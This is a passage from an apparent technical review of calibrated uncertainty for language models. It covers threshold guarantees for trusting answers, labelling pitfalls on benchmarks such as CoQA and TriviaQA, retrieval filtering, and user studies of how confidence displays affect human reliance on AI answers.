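The exact guarantee requires the developer to fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide δ among them. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.0025, and the Hoeffding bound in the example with 200 answers rises from 18.7% to 22.2%. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold without dividing δ. They justify this by citing a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that procedure must stop at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. They acknowledge that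 the guarantee is cleanest for a list fixed in advance.

The safety margin reduces coverage. Lin and Dong measured the effect for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, again with a target of 15%:

| Method | Average error | Coverage | Divisions above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16.6% | 56% | 67 of 100 |
| Hoeffding bound | 11.1% | 30% | 1 of 100 |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 12.6% | 35% | 3 of 100 |
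| Lin and Dong's method | 14.5% | 43% | 14 of 100 |

Their own method adds a small correction and requires every stricter threshold to meet the target as well. It allows more answers to be trusted than the bounds do, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. A larger calibration set also helps in practice. Averaged over two models, increasing the set from 100 to 1,000 answers raised coverage on CoQA from 31% to 46% and reduced the share of divisions above the target from 26% to 13%.

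All these bounds apply to errors as the labels define them. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B got only 11.5% of the questions wrong, which was below the 15% target, so the method trusted every answer. But when Moskvoretskii and colleagues required the answer to contain the reference, the same model got 36% wrong when given no documents. The prompts and questions differed, and requiring the reference's wording can reject correct answers, but a gap this large suggests that the similarity labels accepted many wrong answers.

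The bounds also assume that the calibration data and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that they differ only by chance, so future questions have to resemble the calibration questions, and the model, prompt and search have to stay the same. A threshold set on trivia comes with no guarantee for medical questions. Even if the assumption holds, the bound applies to the average, so a system with 10% errors overall could have 2% on one subject and 30% on another.

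A flaw in the search can also undermine such a guarantee. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* used a related method to filter retrieved passages, with a cut-off set so that about 90% of correct passages should pass. On TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, only 61% of questions had any passage above the cut-off. Removing the passages below it lowered the share of answers consistent with the reference from 65.3% to 49.7%. On ExpertQA, where the search worked better, filtering raised the share from 53.0% to 59.5%. The search had often failed to fetch the correct passage, and a cut-off calibrated on the passages it found can't account for the ones it missed. A change of subject wasn't the cause, because the calibration and test questions came from the same collections.

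### Showing certainty to people

A system can show its certainty and let the user decide, instead of hiding doubtful answers. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, built CERTA, a system with a dashboard for this purpose. CERTA computes how similar the question, the retrieved text and the answer are to one another, then puts the scores in the prompt with an instruction to be honest about certainty. They have not yet tested the dashboard with users. Their experiment used two language models and measured how often the system replied "I don't know" to 30 questions, each paired with relevant, incomplete and irrelevant text.

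The ordinary system gave this reply 106 times. The instruction to be honest raised the count to 124, and adding the similarity between question and text raised it to 149. With all three similarities, it was 142. (The paper gives the total as 240 runs per version, but 30 questions, three texts and two models make 180.) Only four of the questions had a definite factual answer, and most of the others concerned preferences, opinions or morals. We can therefore tell from the counts that the system became more cautious, but not whether it withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. Similarity would also be a poor guide to errors like the one on the altered Stagecoach page.

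In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no certainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or colours marking uncertain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

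| Display | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| One score | 61.7% | 65.7% | no significant change |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Coloured words | 64.8% | 73.0% | no significant change |

No display improved accuracy. Coloured words made participants agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check less. Participants in every group agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones, but no display significantly changed this gap.

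The study's design may have ruled out any improvement. The researchers balanced the questions by correctness and by level of uncertainty, but it is unclear from their description whether they balanced the two independently. If they did, the scores carried no information about which answers were wrong. The study would then have measured how people react to a useless signal, and a better signal might have helped them.

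According to UC Irvine (2025), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, but that explanations that convey uncertainty help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even an informative score may not lead to better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as they should, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when they rejected its advice, their own answers were no better. Passing a question to a person is a kind of second attempt, and it is worthwhile only if that person is more likely than the model to answer correctly, by enough to justify the time it takes.
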